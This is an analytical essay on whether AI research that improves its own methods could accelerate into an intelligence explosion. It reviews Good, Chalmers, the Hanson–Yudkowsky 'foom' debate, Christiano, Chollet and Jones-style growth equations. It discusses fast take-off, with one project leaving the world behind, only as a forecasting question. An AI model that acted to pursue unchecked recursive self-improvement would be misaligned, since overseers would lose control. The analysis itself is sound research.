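# Do Discoveries Accelerate When a Learner Can Apply Its Own Findings? Evidence from Science, Technology and AI

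## What it would mean for discoveries to accelerate

A researcher sometimes finds a better way to do research and then uses it. For example, a chemist who can test ten compounds a week works out how to test eleven. The chemist then makes later discoveries a little sooner, including further improvements to the method. This is a feedback loop in discovery, in which findings raise the rate of further findings. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about where such a loop leads. Some expect progress to speed up sharply once a learner (a person, a laboratory or a machine) can apply its own findings to its research. Others expect findings to keep accumulating gradually, because each new one is harder to get than the last.

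The disagreement now matters in practice. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and that those companies aim to automate their research as well. If applying its own findings can make a learner's discoveries keep accelerating, AI research is a likely place for that to happen first.

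### Good's argument and its missing premise

The usual starting point is I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) supposed that engineers might build machines with the latent intelligence of first a small lizard, then a baby and then, for a little more money, a baby Newton. They could educate the last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, meaning progress "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He thought machine intelligence might have a ceiling but probably did not, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

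In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published three years later, Good (1965) gave the version that people quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

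The argument goes from "better machines" to "explosion" in a single step. That step works only if each improvement is at least as easy as the last for whoever is designing it. The problems may get harder, as long as the designers get better fast enough to keep up.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) starts his argument with AI1, the first machine smarter than its maker, with δ as the margin between them. AI1 makes AI2, which is smarter than AI1 by at least δ, AI2 makes AI3, and after enough steps the series reaches a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Every step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

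A modest change to that premise defeats the conclusion. If every generation improves on its maker by 10 percent, the twenty-fifth is nearly eleven times as capable as the starting point. Chalmers also considers a case in which a 10 percent gain yields only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total gain then never exceeds about 21 percent, however many generations follow. The thesis could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit or if more intelligent systems are not better designers.

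To support the thesis, Chalmers cited Turing, whose advantage in design ability over an average person let him design a computer where the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024) replied in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy ideas were still available, so it cannot show that returns hold up over many rounds of improvement. That seems right, and the same objection applies to any recent burst of progress. Even defenders of an intelligence explosion have treated its size as unsettled. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes the returns on reinvesting cognitive gains as an open problem.

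### Compounding, acceleration and jumps

"Discoveries will accelerate" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may be poor evidence for another.

In the weakest sense of "accelerate", findings compound. The growth rate, meaning the proportional increase of a quantity per unit of time, stays constant, so the quantity grows exponentially. A technology that improves by 10 percent a year doubles about every seven years. Exponential growth can be slow. For example, Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, but twenty years if the quantity doubles every two years.

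A much stronger claim is that the growth rate rises. Growth is then super-exponential, and each doubling takes less time than the last. Chalmers quotes a thought experiment of Yudkowsky's in which machines of human ability need two years of work to double the speed of computers. On the faster computers, they do the next two years' worth of work in one year, the two years' worth after that in six months, then three months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Chalmers says the laws of physics would stop this at some point. Thorstad takes a model that looks less extreme from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months, so about nine further doublings take little more than ten months.

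Progress might also come in jumps. A discontinuity is a sudden jump above the earlier trend, and its size can be measured in years of progress at the old pace. If a technology that normally improves by 10 percent a year improves by 60 percent in one year, it has made about five years of progress in one. If it then goes back to 10 percent a year, the jump has not changed its growth rate. Growth can also speed up without a jump. The computing power that an AI model needs to reach a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of about three a year. *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), attributes this largely to many small changes that add up.

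The table shows three made-up quantities over five periods, with the growth rate for each period in brackets. The linear one gains one unit each period, the exponential one doubles, and the super-exponential one doubles, then triples, then quadruples.

| After period | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 (100%) | 2 (100%) | 2 (100%) |
| 2 | 3 (50%) | 4 (100%) | 6 (200%) |
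| 3 | 4 (33%) | 8 (100%) | 24 (300%) |
| 4 | 5 (25%) | 16 (100%) | 120 (400%) |
| 5 | 6 (20%) | 32 (100%) | 720 (500%) |

The columns can't be told apart after one period, and if the measurements are noisy, a second period might not help much. Even a pattern that fits the data well may not last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Thorstad recalls a famous model from 1960 that projected an infinite population by 2026, but the growth rate fell instead.

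Whether growth accelerates also depends on the scale used to measure it. If we count doublings instead of units, the exponential column becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which plots as a straight line. Chalmers concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which the explosion argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. This matters for measuring AI because, as Thorstad notes, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains in chess and Go ratings. Whether that counts as steady or slowing progress depends on how much improvement a rating point represents.

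A growth rate that rises once and then stays constant is another separate case. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how far the company has automated its own research, describes what lies ahead as "compounding acceleration". If AI makes every researcher four times as productive and then gets no better at helping, progress moves to a faster but steady rate. It keeps accelerating only if the better AI the research produces raises productivity again, and by enough.

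### Why a feedback loop settles so little

Most technologies feed back on themselves. Chan and colleagues give the example of computer chips, which power the tools engineers use to design better chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about technology in general and adds that AI has long had feedback loops. In its models, a loop can die out, sustain exponential growth or produce acceleration, depending on its strength.

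Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in December 1942. Neutrons split uranium atoms and the split atoms release more neutrons, so the loop existed from the start. Fermi had a neutron-absorbing rod pulled out of the pile a few inches at a time, and each time the neutron level rose and then levelled off. After the rod came out a final twelve inches, the level kept climbing and doubled every two minutes. By then each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy from uranium to intelligence, but the arithmetic carries over. Even the runaway reaction grew only exponentially. Its pace also depended on the generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes. A small share of the neutrons emerged late, and this slowed the growth. If the promptly released neutrons alone had multiplied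 by 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Computer chips show that a loop can coexist with diminishing returns, the tendency of further improvements to take more effort as the easier ones run out. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that the regular doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of people working on it. Since the growth rate held steady, productivity in chip research fell to about an eighteenth of what it had been. Better chips presumably did help engineers design the next ones, but not enough to keep the doublings going without many more researchers.

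Thorstad doubts that having machines do the research would change this, and compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first no matter who is fishing. Genewein and colleagues consider how quickly the number of researchers could grow. Chip research took decades to grow 18-fold, but a company could run about 20 times as many copies of an artificial researcher within weeks if it had to install new machines, or within hours if it diverted compute (the computing power for training and running AI models and for testing research ideas) from other work. The two views are compatible, because ideas can get harder to find while the supply of researchers grows faster still, and the outcome then depends on which effect is larger. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that extra copies help less when an experiment takes a fixed time to run. They also mention AlphaZero, a program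 that became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own play, as an example of a feedback loop that reached a plateau.

### Recursive self-improvement, take-off and the magic bullet

In AI, this loop is called recursive self-improvement. AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more. Usage of the term varies widely. Axios' news column *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applies it to AI that helps speed up AI research, while Anthropic reserves it for a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) lists other uses of "self-improvement", from models that revise their own answers to agents that rewrite their own code.

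A model that improves one answer may be no better at improving the next. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore follows Yudkowsky in requiring that recursive self-improvement increase a system's capacity to improve, as well as its performance on tasks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, not only within one program that edits itself. It warns that a growing share of AI in the work does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process. Cunningham and colleagues largely avoid the term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, a rising rate of AI progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power.

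A take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human research ability to far beyond it, and a fast take-off takes months or less. By Thorstad's account, Bostrom reserved "fast" for minutes, hours or days. "Intelligence explosion" also has more than one meaning. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that capabilities go to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues mean an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. The second sense is more useful for working out what might actually happen.

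The boldest claim about self-application is that it would by itself turn slow progress into very fast progress. Someone can reject this claim and still expect a fast take-off, for instance from cheap copies of AI researchers and much more computing power. Anyone who accepts it has to explain why nothing else in the process would limit the speed. Thorstad borrows a calculation from the economist Philippe Aghion: if nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the remaining tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Progress could not accelerate without limit under those conditions, but five years of AI progress could still happen in six months, which would already be an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it.

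Verbal arguments and mathematical models can show which premises lead to acceleration, but not whether those premises are true. Evidence from long-run growth, research productivity within fields and historical cases shows how feedback has affected discovery by human researchers. Small controlled experiments can isolate the effect of letting a learner reuse its findings. Statistical estimates for AI research and records from inside AI companies are the most directly relevant to a fast take-off, but they cover a short period in which people still did much of the work.

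## The argument over recursive self-improvement

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing in blog posts about what would happen once an AI could work on its own design. Yudkowsky expected a sudden rise, nicknamed "foom", in which one project would leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected AI to speed up the whole economy, with no single project getting far ahead. The posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), contain many of the arguments that people now make about recursive self-improvement.

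### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden rise

Yudkowsky had several reasons for thinking that progress might not be smooth. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) begins with cascades, in which one improvement makes a different one possible. For example, settled farmers could trade repeatedly, trade led to records of debts, and those records led to writing. An insight, in his sense, is knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve, as calculus did. A cycle is a cascade that repeats, with its output becoming its next input. His example is Fermi's nuclear pile, where the reaction kept growing because each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, whereas an average of 0.9994 could not have sustained it.

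Yudkowsky keeps the word "recursion" for a system that improves whatever is doing the improving, but he never treated self-application as sufficient by itself. *Recursion, Magic* (2008) gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code that runs faster. A programmer could run the compiler on itself. Suppose the new version is 20 percent faster and uses the time it saves to look for more optimisations. The next version might be 24 percent faster than the original and the one after that 24.8 percent, but the series never gets past 25 because each round gains only a fifth as much as the one before. Eurisko, a 1980s program that rewrote its own rules, also ran out of improvements.

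Yudkowsky focused on the strength of the loop, and in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) he proposed a way to test it. If a friend who earns $100,000 a year buys a bond that pays $500 a year and spends the $500, the friend's income rises once but doesn't compound. The test for whether someone's earnings feed back on themselves is to give them an extra $10,000 and see whether their later income rises. It will if they invest half of any money they receive, but not if they buy the same $100 bond every year regardless.

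Yudkowsky then applied the test to computer chips, whose power was doubling about every eighteen months. He guessed that the doubling might take nineteen months if Intel's engineers had to work with ten-year-old computers, and seventeen if they had computers from ten years in the future, which would make the loop weak. A reader objected that engineers need current computers to simulate the chips they are designing. Yudkowsky guessed that they would manage with clusters of older machines, and invited anyone who worked at Intel to correct him. He contrasted Intel's engineers with engineers who are software running on the chips they design. Chips six doublings ahead would make those engineers, and their research, 64 times as fast.

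In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that strong loops could lead to a sudden rise. Under roughly constant pressure, natural selection improved brains at a steady or slightly rising rate. Human brains, which have hardly changed since people began farming, produced technology that grew more or less exponentially. He argued that if minds start improving minds, progress should either peter out or become far faster than anything people are used to. Anything in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

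One reader answered that the equation in the post, dy/dt = my, has no keyhole. It describes exponential growth, with m setting the speed. With time in years, an m of 0.07 means a doubling about every ten years, 0.7 means every year and 7 means every five weeks. The equation doesn't make very slow or very fast growth more likely than growth in between. Another reader asked how Yudkowsky could call a gradual take-off unlikely when he also thought that nobody could calculate the course of a fast one. He replied that an astronomer who can't predict an asteroid's path can still estimate how small a keyhole it must pass through to hit the Earth. His reply would be fair if an AI's growth rate could be anything. But people do the early work on an AI, and it depends on a human economy for its machines, so for some time human timescales limit how fast it can grow.

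### What the pile comparison assumes

A reader of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* complained that the story of Fermi's pile establishes nothing Hanson would have disputed. Yudkowsky and Hanson both accepted that a loop can run away once its multiplication factor passes 1, but they disagreed about whether an AI's loop would. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate beforehand that his uranium pile would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2013 that nobody had a comparable theory of research.

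Discoveries also differ from one another more than fissions do. One splitting atom is much like another, so the factor stays the same until someone changes the pile. Yudkowsky noted that a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code repeatedly, and has to invent a new one each time. He suggested looking at the average factor over many improvements. But that average can start above 1 and fall below it as the easy improvements run out. The pile shows what happens if the factor stays above 1, but whether it would do so for AI is in dispute.

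The comparison with a nuclear pile might also understate the speed. An AI could look for ways around whatever was slowing it down, whereas uranium bricks, as Yudkowsky remarks, do not push a control rod back out. A pile can also pass the threshold just by getting bigger. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagines a similar case, in which an AI that has almost stalled gets 10,000 times as much computing power. That might make it only ten times as fast at finding improvements, but each improvement would apply to far more hardware than before, which could be enough to get the loop going.

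A commenter on a repost of *AI Go Foom*, one of Hanson's posts from the debate, put the condition more simply. If each finding makes the next one harder by a factor x and the learner more able by a factor y, the time needed for each finding is x/y times the time needed for the last. If difficulty rises by 10 percent a step and ability by 20 percent, each step takes about 8 percent less time than the one before. If the first step took a year, the whole infinite series would take twelve years. With the two percentages swapped, each step would take 9 percent longer than the one before, and the fiftieth would take about seventy years. The commenter asked what reason we have to believe that x is smaller than y. Yudkowsky's main answer came from human evolution.

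### What human evolution can show

Natural selection is an inefficient way to improve a design. By Yudkowsky's formulas, a mutation that raises fitness by 3 percent has only a 6 percent chance of spreading through a population, and the spread takes 875 generations in a population of 500,000. Selection involves no planning, and the brains it produced were never used to design better ones. Yet evolution from *Australopithecus*, an early human ancestor, to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and evolution from there to modern humans took only about 1.8 million more. Better brains do not seem to have become harder and harder to find. Yudkowsky reasoned that if a process without foresight got steady returns, a mind that could put its gains back into the search should do much better.

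He admitted that the fossils are arbitrary markers, since nobody knows how much ability increased between one and the next. Brain size gives him a better argument. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought diminishing returns, a more efficient brain design would have led to smaller brains that did the same work using less energy. Human brains instead grew to around four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better designs must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

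This is decent evidence that there was no steep wall on the way up to human intelligence. It is much weaker evidence about research, because evolutionary fitness is measured by surviving offspring. Yudkowsky himself distinguishes gains in thinking from gains in fitness, and mentions that John von Neumann, a mathematician reputed to be the smartest person who ever lived, had one child. He also concedes that fitness can exaggerate small differences in ability, because if everyone wants the cleverest available mate, being very slightly cleverer gives a large reproductive advantage, and brains can keep growing even when each step adds little ability.

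He also thinks competition among human ancestors probably came to depend more on brains. Selection for better brains would then have grown stronger over time, which could have hidden the rising difficulty of improving them. But he argues that stronger selection could hide only so much. Mutations with very small benefits almost always disappear, so if the returns had fallen far enough, brains would have stopped improving altogether.

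The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a different problem in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay on how gradually AI might transform the world. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology or do science, so nothing rewarded partial progress towards those abilities, and the benefits arrived quickly once a few changes made them possible. AI developers look for useful abilities from the beginning, so they should pick up the partial gains. This is a strong objection to predicting a jump in AI from the gap between chimpanzees and humans, which *Hard Takeoff* itself calls only a light suggestion. But it leaves open how hard research ability is to improve. Evolution produced scientists without selecting for science, which if anything suggests that the last steps were easy.

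Humans are also far more numerous than chimpanzees, and they can talk. Perhaps most of the difference in what the two species have achieved comes from many people sharing what they know, which would make it the result of a threshold that a species crosses only once. Yudkowsky, who discusses this objection at length, suggests that humans may be barely over the threshold, since AIs could copy themselves and transfer whole skills to one another. But he allows that the first 1 percent of sharing might be worth more than the other 99. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson reads the research on human uniqueness as showing that language and cultural evolution came from several modest improvements to the brain, without a clear change in its architecture. This fits Yudkowsky's cascades as well as it fits Hanson's own view that progress consists of many small steps.

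### Many small findings

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools that improve one another, keep the improvements to itself and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He accepted that tools help to make better tools, but argued that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in all of human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

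Hanson argued that a few key insights are rarely enough, and that most tools also need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of people who build and use them. His real-life example of an UberTool was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team built tools for building tools but never got far ahead of everyone else. In *Recursion, Magic* Yudkowsky replied that a mouse helps with only part of the work, so the loop was too weak. He said things might have gone differently if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. In a comment on that post, Hanson asked why only changes to a mind's own architecture should count as recursive. He pointed out that many innovations in history had opened up new things for people to improve, but had very rarely changed the growth rate.

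Hanson also thought that what a system knows matters more than how it is built. He agreed with Douglas Lenat, who had written Eurisko and then turned to Cyc, an enormous hand-made collection of common-sense knowledge. Lenat had concluded that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. If he was right, an AI that redesigned its own learning algorithm would gain little until it had also acquired a great deal of knowledge, which takes time and is easier to get by trading with others. Yudkowsky thought that facts were useless without the right algorithms, and wrote in *Hard Takeoff* that he wouldn't fear Cyc on a computer the size of the Moon. Today's language models partly support both views. They run on general learning algorithms, which fits Yudkowsky's view, but much of their ability comes from having absorbed a large part of what people have written.

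The remaining disagreement was over secrecy. Hanson expected information to leak between rivals, so a leader would not stay far ahead for long. Yudkowsky agreed that leaks matter but put more weight on how fast a project's output becomes its input. By 2013 he had softened his position slightly. He acknowledged that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared ideas, and said he no longer found a take-off spread across many AI projects completely unthinkable.

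Hanson held much the same view in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023). He wrote that three things are each quite rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that broadly improve abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. Getting all three at once seems to require a lot of luck. A reader pointed out that the three may not be independent, because an AI that could improve itself would probably also make lumpy progress. The chance of getting them together could then be much higher than the product of their separate probabilities.

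Small findings can add up quickly. A thousand improvements of 1 percent each multiply performance by about 21,000. Finding them takes researchers twenty years at fifty a year, but only two at five hundred a year. Yudkowsky cites one of Hanson's own forecasts, in which the world economy eventually doubles between once a month and once a year, whereas at recent growth rates a doubling takes more than two decades. The need for thousands of small insights is a reason to doubt that one small team would race ahead of the world, but the world as a whole could still speed up.

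### Weaker systems before strong ones

Christiano's essay gives a more direct reason to expect a gradual start. He argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is very good at it, and that people will already be using the mediocre one. Progress should therefore speed up over several steps. He defined a slow take-off as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

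In a 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky said he expected regulation and slow adoption to keep early AI out of most of the economy, so world output might not double in four years before much more capable systems arrived. This is a serious objection to using world output as the warning sign. AI research has fewer such barriers, so a mediocre self-improver could have a large effect there while most industries changed little.

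The nuclear pile is consistent with Christiano's view, even though a small change in its multiplication factor k, from 0.9994 to 1.0006, leads to a completely different outcome. Below the threshold of 1, each neutron that enters the pile starts a chain that eventually dies out, and the average size of that chain is 1/(1 − k). The average is 10 neutrons at 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and nearly 1,700 at 0.9994, which is why Fermi's team saw the neutron level rise at every step. If AI research behaves similarly, its feedback loop should have large and growing effects before it can run without people. How long that warning lasts depends on how quickly developers go from one level to the next.

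### Who has to prove what

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts very fast growth. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he rejects the claim that growth will then stay exponential or faster through several further orders of magnitude. He calls that claim extraordinary, meaning that it is improbable before we look at the evidence and so needs many excellent reasons to support it. One reason he gives for doubting it is that ideas tend to get harder to find.

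Yudkowsky starts from the opposite default. He sees no reason why improving minds should suddenly become much harder just above the human level, so he puts the burden of proof on those who predict a sudden slowdown. Whether fast growth looks extraordinary depends a good deal on what we compare it with, such as other technologies, the whole economy or the evolution of brains. Yudkowsky complained that when two people choose different comparisons, neither has a way to persuade the other.

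Thorstad's demand for evidence is reasonable for the hypothesis he has in mind, in which machines end up as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice. A fast take-off in the sense of years of progress within months requires much less growth, so claiming one should require less evidence. Thorstad also doesn't show when diminishing returns would become strong enough to slow progress. That could happen before AI reaches human research ability, or only after a very fast rise.

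In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued against an intelligence explosion by pointing to how existing self-improving systems have behaved. Science, he wrote, is already such a system, because it produces the knowledge and tools that scientists use to do more science. The number of scientists and the money they spend have grown exponentially, but progress looks roughly linear. Physics, for example, arguably progressed no more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. Chollet attributed this to bottlenecks, diminishing returns and reactions from the surrounding system, such as the growing effort it takes to coordinate more researchers.

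Calling progress in physics "linear" is partly a judgement about importance, because it is hard to say what would count as an equal amount of physics in two half-centuries. If Chollet is right that exponentially growing effort has produced linear results, each further unit of progress needs a fixed multiple of the effort before it. Under the same relationship, progress would be much faster if the supply of artificial researchers grew much faster than the supply of scientists ever has, for as long as that growth continued. Chollet's evidence therefore bears mainly on whether the loop could itself supply the growing effort it needs. Human science has never had to do that, because population and economic growth supplied most of the extra scientists.

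Yudkowsky could also reply that human brains stayed the same throughout the history of science. He stresses that people could never use the gains from farming or computers to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, while an AI could make the equivalent changes to itself. Chollet doubts that this makes much difference, because he thinks most human intelligence is outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, which people have been improving all along.

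### Where the predictions differ

Yudkowsky's test for chip engineers can be applied to AI research with little change. It would measure how much researchers slow down when they have last year's AI models instead of this year's. Everyone in this argument can accept that they would slow down somewhat. Self-sustaining acceleration also requires each generation of models to help enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of building the next. If Chollet is right, that help should fall short, and progress should level off when outside inputs stop growing.

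Hanson and Yudkowsky also differ on how lumpy progress is, meaning how much of it comes from a few large innovations rather than many small ones. AI Impacts reports that Hanson would like to see examples of large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. His view would be weaker if a handful of ideas explained most of the progress in AI. It would also be weaker if a leading company's advantage kept widening as it automated more of its own research, because he expects rivals to learn enough from one another to catch up. Neither result would settle how fast AI as a whole can improve.

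Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding near-term events on which they disagreed, but they did differ on how likely an AI was to earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. That result favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, although both men had thought it unlikely.

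## Mathematical models of discovery that feeds on itself

The reader who commented on *AI Go Foom* described a race between the rising difficulty of findings and the rising ability of the learner. In 1995, Charles Jones, who later worked on the chip research study described earlier, published an equation for a similar race. His model was meant to explain why economic growth had stayed steady while the number of researchers kept rising. Most recent models of AI that improves AI start from this equation, including those in Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which examines how explosive that improvement could become.

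### With a fixed number of researchers

The equation is

dA/dt = k · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology. In work on AI it usually means efficiency, or how much a system gets done with a given amount of compute. The left-hand side is the improvement in A per unit of time, L is the amount of research labour, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated effort and the difficulty of coordinating people. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52 percent. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

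Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = k · L^λ · A^(−β)

If L stays the same, the growth rate depends only on A. With β at 0.4, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.4), or about 0.76, so each doubling takes about 1.32 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take about 16, 21 and 28. A keeps growing forever, but its growth rate keeps falling. The model already includes a feedback loop, because A has a positive exponent in the first equation. Better technology therefore helps researchers make bigger improvements, but not by enough to keep the growth rate constant.

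For the growth rate to stay constant, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Technology then grows λ/β times as fast as research labour. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, for example, A can grow about 15 percent a year when the number of researchers grows 10 percent a year. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. If research labour has been growing steadily for a long time, r is also the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Jones thought that population growth had supplied the extra researchers needed for steady growth.

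*Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes a rival explanation of the same history, in which a product can keep improving exponentially with constant research effort. A larger population develops more kinds of goods, and the extra researchers spread across them, so the effort on each good stays about the same. The two explanations fit the history of the whole economy equally well, but their predictions would differ sharply if a huge AI workforce concentrated on one technology. If ideas for that technology did not get harder to find, β would be zero and its growth would accelerate for any λ above zero. Figures from Bloom and colleagues are evidence against this, at least for chips, because research productivity fell within that single technology.

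### Letting AI do the research

Suppose that AI systems now do all of the research on a fixed stock of compute. If C is the number of AI researchers that the compute can run when A is 1, then L = C·A, since doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = k · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now k·C^λ·A^(λ−β). As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. Since r is λ/β, growth accelerates if r is above 1. Ideas get harder to find as quickly as before, but better technology now supplies the extra researchers, whereas in Jones's model they came from population growth.

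Papers in this field define r differently. Here it always means λ/β, while Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. The two quantities both equal 1 at the threshold but differ elsewhere. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, for example, λ/β is 1.5 and Ord's r is 1.2.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the threshold with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes 2 papers, so a single researcher achieves it in two months, and the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers, they need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. But if the second doubling takes only 3 papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up as long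 as each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

In the equation, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases in which λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| β | r | First four doublings (months) | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 | 5.8 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 | 20.2 years |

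Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold increase. In the top row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 7.7 years. Mathematicians call the date at which the curve goes to infinity a singularity. Even so, the first three doublings take more than two and a half years, too slow to count as a fast take-off.

r determines whether growth accelerates, but how fast it is depends heavily on how long the first doubling takes. If automation added so many researchers that the first doubling took one month, every time in the table would shrink to a twelfth. A thousandfold gain would then take about six months with r at 1.5 and about 20 months with r at 0.75. Forethought works through a similar case in which r is 0.7, researchers don't duplicate each other's work and the first doubling takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so AI software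 gets about 30 times better in a little under a year. A feedback loop too weak to sustain acceleration could therefore still produce a fast take-off if the first doubling were short enough.

Duplicated effort also affects the pace. If λ were 1 and r were still 1.5, successive doublings would take 12, 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months, much less than in the top row.

### Tasks that AI can't do

The simple model switches from human to AI researchers all at once. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition, in which growth accelerates only if the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is r. The second measures how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, and the third how strongly AI's capability responds to more efficient algorithms. The last two are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. In the simple model their product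 is 1, so r has to exceed 1. If their product is 0.5, r has to exceed 2.

Research effort may respond weakly because some tasks still need people. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed this in a 2017 paper that Cunningham and colleagues treat as the foundation of the economics of recursive self-improvement. In the paper's model, work consists of many tasks, and machines gradually take over more of them. If every task is essential, so that doing more of one can't make up for doing too little of another, the slowest tasks eventually determine the overall pace. Aghion calculated that when a tenth of a process can't get faster, the whole process can speed up at most tenfold.

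With the same one-tenth in Jones's equation, the loop soon weakens. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 10 of them on tasks that only people can do, and AI's speed on the rest rises in proportion to A. The first doubling of A cuts the project to 55 days. Once A has risen 16-fold, the project takes about 16 days, and another doubling saves less than three. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 throughout, but growth speeds up only until A reaches 4.5 times its starting level. The growth rate is then just 13 percent higher than at the start, and it falls as A rises further.

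However, people's share of the work can shrink. If better AI takes over half of the remaining human tasks, the human part falls from 10 days to 5, and the maximum speed-up rises from tenfold to twentyfold. The maximum can keep rising as long as AI keeps learning new tasks.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a model of AI research by treating capability and efficiency separately. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Raising efficiency is like adding more automated researchers. The simple model counts only this kind of growth, so it implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If some research problems are out of reach for any number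 of mediocre researchers, the loop also needs discoveries that extend what AI can do, and these may not get harder at the same rate as discoveries that improve efficiency.

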